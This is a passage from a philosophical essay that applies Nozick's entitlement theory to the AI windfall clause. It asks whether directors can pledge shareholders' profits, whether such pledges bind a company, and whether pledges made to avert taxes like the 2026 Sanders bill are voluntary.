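A leading developer can sign a windfall clause without being forced to and still fail to transfer the money justly. On Nozick's theory, a gift is a just transfer only if the giver owns the thing and gives it voluntarily. The developer's directors promise money that would otherwise go to shareholders, and they may do so because they fear a tax. Nozick says little about companies or contracts, so applying his theory to them is largely a reconstruction.

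### Can directors give away their shareholders' money?

The best-known case against managers giving away company profits is the economist Milton Friedman's 1970 essay in the *New York Times Magazine*. He argued that managers are employees of a company's owners, so a manager who gives profits to a good cause is spending "someone else's money". In effect, the manager taxes the shareholders and decides how to spend the proceeds. Shareholders who care about the cause can donate their own dividends. A follower of Nozick could make the same complaint, since a trustee who gives a client's savings to charity without permission has still taken them.

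Friedman accepted that some owners want something other than profit. O'Keefe and colleagues mention Newman's Own, a food company owned entirely by a charitable foundation. Its managers pass on all the profits because the owner wants them to. Anthropic is a milder case. It is a public benefit corporation, so its stockholders can't say they expected managers to think only of profit.

Friedman also accepted spending that pays for itself, such as improving a town to attract workers, though he thought it hypocritical to call this social responsibility. Much of the case for signing a windfall clause early is likewise that it would benefit the company. If the promise costs shareholders 65 cents a share but makes recruitment enough easier to gain them a dollar a share, the directors have served them well.

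People who buy shares later have less to complain about. Suppose a company has a billion shares worth $100 each and signs a clause with an expected cost of $649 million. If investors understand the clause, the share price should fall to about $99.35, leaving aside any benefits. Someone who buys at that price gets what they paid for, a share in a company with a windfall clause. When Google filed to sell shares to the public in 2004, it said it intended to give about 1 per cent of its equity and profits to its foundation, and it followed through the next year. Anthropic announced its proposed fund about a month before its own share offering closed, so buyers could have known that the company might set aside 5 per cent or more of its stock.

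The consent of the people who hold shares on the day the company signs therefore matters most. Directors could ask them to vote, but if the pledge passed by 70 per cent to 30, the company would still give away money that would have gone to people who voted no. The best answer on an entitlement view is that the objectors accepted majority rule when they bought shares in a company whose charter provided for it. That is weaker consent than agreeing to the pledge itself, especially if nobody had imagined such a pledge at the time. A scrupulous company could offer to buy out the objectors at the old price of $100 a share. In the example, it would pay $30 billion for 300 million shares still worth about $29.8 billion, a net cost of only $195 million.

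English law would sometimes require something close to this consent. *England & Wales & Windfalls*, a post on whether the clause would work under English law, concludes that directors could sign it without breaching their duties. But if the clause paid in shares and the company's constitution did not already allow this, unsupportive shareholders could block it. On an entitlement view, their power to block it is a reason to prefer paying in shares.

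American courts mostly ask instead whether the directors used reasonable judgment. According to O'Keefe and colleagues, Delaware courts defer to directors even when a donation's benefits to the company are intangible or uncertain. When they wrote, only one Delaware case had tested what counts as a reasonable amount. Shareholders of the oil company Occidental Petroleum had challenged its gifts to an art museum, and the two sides disagreed about whether these came to 7 per cent of net income or more than 15 per cent. The court approved a settlement that included the gifts without deciding who was right.

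Although a payment of hundreds of billions of dollars might still look unreasonable, O'Keefe and colleagues judge the clause by its expected cost at signing, and they compare it to stock options. In 2005 Facebook, which investors had valued at $100 million earlier that year, granted its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, options that eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax. That sum would have been absurd pay at a company of that size, but the options were worth far less when Facebook granted them.

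The estimate of $649 million follows the same reasoning. Discounting shrinks the first payment of $488 billion, due 41 years after 2019, to about $6.5 billion. Each later payment is worth 10 per cent less than the one before, so all the payments together are worth ten times the first, or $64.9 billion. Multiplying that by the 1 per cent chance of a windfall gives $649 million.

This defence weakens as the windfall gets closer. The table holds the payment at $488 billion a year and varies the delay and the odds. Only the first row comes from the 2020 report.

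| First payment due in | Chance of owing it | Present cost if certain | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 years | 1% | $64.9 billion | $0.65 billion |
| 20 years | 10% | $593 billion | $59 billion |
| 10 years | 25% | $1.7 trillion | $425 billion |
| 5 years | 50% | $2.9 trillion | $1.4 trillion |

Directors who signed in the last situation would struggle to show that goodwill and easier recruitment were worth $1.4 trillion. They could reply that the company would also be worth far more by then, since the clause takes just under a tenth of a $5 trillion profit however likely that profit is. This makes the size of the gift look more reasonable, but it doesn't show that the gift pays for itself.

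Nobody knows which row best describes today's developers. If Anthropic's revenue kept growing by 45 per cent a quarter, its rate in the third quarter of 2026, and its profit margin stayed the same, its profits would pass 1 per cent of GWP in about three and a half years. Growth that fast rarely lasts, but a 1 per cent chance of a windfall in four decades is no longer an obvious assumption. O'Keefe and colleagues called the project time-sensitive because they expected a firm with a clear prospect of a windfall to be less likely to sign.

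On an entitlement view, though, a low expected cost can't replace permission. If I bet your car without your permission, I violate your rights even if I have a 99 per cent chance of winning. Directors need permission from the company's charter, a shareholder vote or the terms on which the company sold its shares.

### Can a company bind itself?

Even if every shareholder agrees, the company may regret the promise when the money arrives. Whether the distributor can then enforce it depends on what rights a promise creates, and libertarians disagree about this.

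In *The Ethics of Liberty* (1982), Rothbard argues that the law should enforce transfers of property, not promises. If Smith lends Jones $1,000 in return for $1,100 a year later, Smith acquires a title to the $1,100. If Jones doesn't pay, he is keeping Smith's property. But if Jones merely promises to give Smith $1,100 as a present, Smith acquires no title, and Jones may change his mind even if Smith has made plans for the money. A windfall clause looks like a promised present, because the distributor gives the company nothing in return.

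A company could get round this by transferring something now. It can't hand over profits it has not made, but it can issue securities. O'Keefe and colleagues mention contingent convertible bonds, which a nonprofit would hold from the start but could turn into shares only if the company earned windfall profits. On Rothbard's view, the company could not take back these bonds, just as it could not take back a car it had given away.

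The legal scholar Randy Barnett, also a libertarian, thinks promises can bind without such devices. In *A Consent Theory of Contract* (1986), he argues that people are bound when they have shown, by words or conduct, an intention to be legally bound to transfer rights. A promise to give a present can therefore be enforceable if the giver makes it formally enough, even if the giver privately had reservations. A company that signed a detailed windfall clause, announced it and made small payments for years could hardly deny that it meant to be bound.

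Nozick is probably closer to Barnett, since he thinks a free system would let people sell themselves into slavery. Rothbard rejects this because he thinks nobody can give up control of their own will. If a person can sign away their freedom, a company can presumably sign away a fifth of its profits above 1 per cent of gross world product.

English courts will enforce a promise to make a gift if the giver makes it in a deed (a formal written document) or if the other side provides something in return. *England & Wales & Windfalls* recommends doing both. According to the post, a much larger problem is what happens if the company breaks the contract.

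Suppose a company about to earn a windfall transfers its best model to a firm that has not signed the Windfall Clause, and takes shares in that firm as payment. English courts usually order a company that breaks a contract to pay damages rather than to do what it promised. The judge would have to estimate how likely the lost payments were, and would award nothing for them if the windfall seemed to be remote speculation.

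A company might profit from breaking the contract even after the windfall has arrived. If it owed $100 billion, it could refuse to pay, spend $1 billion on lawyers and face a 40 per cent chance of having to pay in full. Refusing would then cost it $41 billion on average. Some economists defend such breaches as efficient, but on an entitlement view the company would be keeping money to which the distributor had a right.

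Careful drafting would prevent some attempts to escape the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that selling the AI for cash would not work, because the price would count as profit. Suppose the AI is worth $3 trillion and the clause takes two-thirds of any profit from it. The shareholders get $1 trillion if the company keeps the AI, and less if it sells for anything below $3 trillion. To block other manoeuvres, the post on English law suggests listing forbidden transactions in the contract and requiring notice before the company transfers its technology. A general promise to act in good faith may not be enough, because English courts have often read such promises narrowly. O'Keefe and colleagues also propose that the company pay the distributor's legal fees and share any AI that would give it an advantage in court.

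Competition law is a smaller risk. If several developers signed and publicly urged others to follow, British regulators might treat this as an arrangement to restrict competition, which would make the clauses void. The post considers this unlikely but advises companies not to publicise their signatures loudly. That advice would be awkward to follow because companies sign partly to win goodwill, investors need to know the terms, and the clause that Bova and colleagues modelled takes effect only if every competitor joins.

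OpenAI's profit cap was a commitment that ended without a breach of contract. From 2019, the company's first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. Anything above that belonged to the nonprofit, which gave up its claim in exchange for a stake of about 26 per cent when OpenAI dropped the cap in October 2025.

Whether the nonprofit gained by exchanging the cap for shares depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. The figures here assume, for illustration, that the caps added up to $1 trillion, and they leave out the nonprofit's warrant for more shares. Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, gives the company's value in June 2026 as $850 billion. At that value the nonprofit would have received nothing under the cap, whereas its shares are worth about $221 billion. If OpenAI became worth $5 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $4 trillion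 under the cap, but its shares would be worth $1.3 trillion. The two arrangements are equal at about $1.35 trillion. The nonprofit is better off with shares below that value, but it gave up most in the extreme outcomes that a windfall clause is for.

On an entitlement view, the exchange was valid if the nonprofit freely agreed to it. But its board also controlled the company, so the same people were on both sides of the bargain. The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed the plan on the public's behalf and let it proceed after OpenAI made concessions. Under a windfall clause, the distributor would hold the right to the pledged money and could release the company from its pledge, so it must also be able to refuse.

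Anthropic's proposed fund would bind the company even less. Anthropic speaks of "committing" shares, but the company itself would own the fund, and Rothbard's and Barnett's theories both require a second party to receive the rights. The board would have discretion over later additions, which would make them more clearly voluntary, but nobody outside the company could demand them. Many philanthropic pledges bind donors just as little. The Giving Pledge, for example, is a nonbinding commitment by billionaires to donate more than half their wealth. The Founders Pledge, by contrast, binds technology entrepreneurs to give away a set percentage of what they earn when they sell their shares.

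### Pledging to avoid a tax

O'Keefe and colleagues list avoiding heavy taxes and expropriation among the reasons to sign, so some pledges may be closer to payments made under threat than to gifts.

Nozick holds that other people's actions make a choice non-voluntary only if they had no right to act as they did. He gives the example of twenty-six women and twenty-six men who all want to marry, where each group agrees on how to rank the other from A to Z. The two As marry, then the two Bs, and so on, until the last man and the last woman can only marry each other or stay single. Both would have preferred someone else, but Nozick concludes that their marriage is voluntary because everyone who narrowed their options had a right to do so. He says the same about a worker who must choose between a bad job and starvation, if everyone else has acted within their rights.

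Suppose a company signs a windfall clause because its best engineers threaten to leave if it doesn't. The engineers have a right to leave, so the company signs voluntarily, even if reluctantly. If it signs because a mob threatens to burn down its data centres, the pledge is not voluntary, because the mob has no right to burn them down. If it signs because a government threatens a tax, whether the pledge is voluntary depends on whether the tax would be just.

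If the company owes compensation under the proviso, the state may collect it. Threatening to do so is no more coercive than threatening to sue over an unpaid bill, and the pledge is an early payment of a debt. If the company owes nothing, a redistributive tax would be unjust on Nozick's view, and signing only to escape it would be no more voluntary than handing your wallet to a mugger. A demand can also be partly just. If a company owes $6 billion and pledges $50 billion because the government threatens to seize everything, the government has collected a $6 billion debt and extorted the other $44 billion.

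Cohen objects to defining force in terms of rights. On that definition, he says, a criminal serving a just sentence is not forced to stay in prison. The philosopher Serena Olsaretti proposes instead that a choice is not voluntary if someone makes it because they have no acceptable alternative. She imagines a woman who lives in a desert city and would die trying to cross the desert. Nobody has wronged the woman, but she does not stay voluntarily.

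This definition could reverse Nozick's verdicts. A company that signs to avoid a 30 per cent tax does so voluntarily, because it has an acceptable alternative: it could pay the tax and keep trillions of dollars. A worker with no savings and one terrible job offer has no acceptable alternative, so he does not take the job voluntarily. Nozick's defender could reply that his definition matters only for property, where it settles whether a transfer wronged the person who made it. That is reasonable, but it means we can't infer much about how free someone was from the fact that they acted voluntarily.

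A company might sign the pledge because it thinks a tax is likely in fifteen years, even though nobody has threatened one. If the tax would be unjust, a strict reading of Nozick suggests the pledge is not voluntary. But people buy locks because of burglars, and nobody thinks the locksmith must return the money. Who gets paid seems to matter. A locksmith has no part in burglary, and an independent body that distributes the windfall has no part in taxing the company, so both can keep what they receive. A government that makes the threat and takes the money has a much weaker claim to it.

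Union Minière's offer to the colonial government of the Belgian Congo is a harder case. If the company had owned its uranium justly, the offer would look like a payment to avert unjust nationalisation. But its title came from the conquest of Katanga, so it had little right to complain about the threat of losing the mines. The colonial government, which owed its power to the same conquest, had no right to demand money for them either. Only the Congolese could have made a just demand, and they took no part in the decision. About twenty years later, the independent Congo nationalised the company's mines.

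American AI companies came under similar pressure in 2026. In June, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a one-time 50 per cent tax on the stock of the biggest AI firms, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026). The stock would go into a sovereign wealth fund, an investment fund that a government owns. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the fund would pay dividends and provide money for housing and other public needs. Half of OpenAI would have been worth about $425 billion at the time.

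Bao (2026) reports that Sanders argued AI's wealth must benefit everyone because AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge. On an entitlement view, using knowledge that nobody owns creates no debt, and any debt under the proviso would depend on other people's losses, not on a company's share price. So if the bill were a credible threat, a company that pledged shares to prevent it would not be acting voluntarily in Nozick's sense, except for any part of the pledge it already owed.

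President Trump proposed a friendlier version. According to Bao, he told reporters on 5 June that he wanted the government to hold equity in leading AI developers, so that the public would become partners in them. Stan reports that no legal mechanism for this existed, although the government had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM. A month later, Trump said technology companies would make "a contribution to the people of our country". He did not explain what form it would take, according to Chow (2026), in *Trump hints at public ‘contribution’ from US AI firms, sparking speculation*.

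Bao cites a report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, himself suggested government stakes to the administration in early 2025. Fortune (2026) reports that he met Sanders to discuss a public fund that would hold AI companies' stock. In July, according to Moon (2026), he was suggesting that leading AI companies give 5 per cent of their equity to an American sovereign fund. OpenAI may give away its own shares if its owners agree. But if the government forced its rivals to match the gift, OpenAI's consent would not make their contributions voluntary. Nozick would prefer a contract in which each company gave only if the others agreed to give too.

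Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. If giving up 5 per cent of a company would certainly prevent regulation from taking 50 per cent, it is worth doing when the chance of that loss is above one in ten. Bao thought the Sanders bill unlikely to pass because Republicans were sceptical. But the companies had other reasons to please the government. According to Chow, it had issued an emergency export order in June that forced Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models worldwide.

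None of this proves that anyone coerced the companies, but Nozick's discussion of blackmail in chapter 4 offers a useful test. He asks whether the person paying would be just as well off if the other party had nothing to do with them. A car buyer would be worse off, because they would have no car, but someone who pays a blackmailer for silence would be just as well off. A company that gives the government shares in exchange for being left alone is more like the blackmailer's victim, unless the government would only have collected what the company owed. If the government were protecting the company's property or buying its services, the exchange would be more like buying a car.

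Chinese companies have even less room to refuse. China's company law requires firms to "bear social responsibilities", which O'Keefe and colleagues consider a promising start for a windfall clause, though the provision is not enforceable. In April 2021 regulators fined Alibaba a record 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its market position. That September, during a government campaign for "common prosperity", Alibaba pledged 100 billion yuan to social causes. On Nozick's account, the pledge was voluntary only if the pressure on Alibaba was just or the company would have given the money without it.

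### People nobody asked

The people whom AI leaves worse off have less choice than any company, because the proviso lets owners exclude them from a resource without their consent, as long as the owners fully compensate them.

Suppose landowners gain $50,000 a year for each person they shut out, and each of those people falls $6,000 a year short of their baseline. The landowners pay the $6,000 and keep $44,000. If each person could have refused, the two sides might have split the $44,000 equally, and the person would have received $28,000 in all. Having no say over the price costs that person $22,000 a year, nearly four times the compensation. For 100 million people, that is $2.2 trillion a year.

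Nozick has a reason for letting owners go ahead without asking. In chapter 4, he is more willing to let people cross others' boundaries when finding and bargaining with everyone beforehand would cost too much. Nobody can tell in advance which 100 million people will fall below their baseline. If all of them had a veto, each could hold out for most of the gain, and a single refusal could block a project that would benefit everybody.

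But this explains only why they have no veto, not why the landowners should keep the entire gain, since a court could award more than $6,000 afterwards, when everyone knew who had lost. Nozick could reply that, like the herder, these people never had a title to sell, so the loss of the other $22,000 wrongs nobody. That won't satisfy someone who thinks the freedom to use the land was worth bargaining over.

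A windfall clause would not give them a say either, because the company and the distributor would agree on the rates years before anyone knew who would need the money. But these people would not be parties to the contract, so they would not give up any claim by it. If a signatory paid out $245 billion and the distributor shared it among the 100 million, each would receive $2,450 and could still demand the remaining $3,550 from the owners responsible. Even a clause stating that its payments settled every claim could not bind people who had never agreed to it.

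O'Keefe and colleagues suggest elections and a right to challenge the distributor in court. These would let people affect where the money goes, but not how much there is. People could affect the amount only if the distributor consulted them before agreeing on the rates, much as a union consults its members before negotiating a wage. The distributor could not consent for 100 million people in Nozick's sense unless each of them had authorised it, but it could ask for more than the minimum.

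The timing would matter too. O'Keefe and colleagues think it is better to discuss a new social contract while economic conditions are calm, before some people are far richer and others are resentful. Workers also have more bargaining power before AI can replace them, because they can still strike.

Some losses are also hard to estimate without asking the people who bore them. Full compensation covers whatever a person valued about their old life, so a herder who loved herding is due more than one who was glad to stop. A distributor that did not ask would probably pay everyone the average. If half of the 100 million people had lost $2,000 a year and the other half $10,000, paying each person $6,000 a year would leave 50 million people $4,000 short, and they could still claim the difference from the owners.
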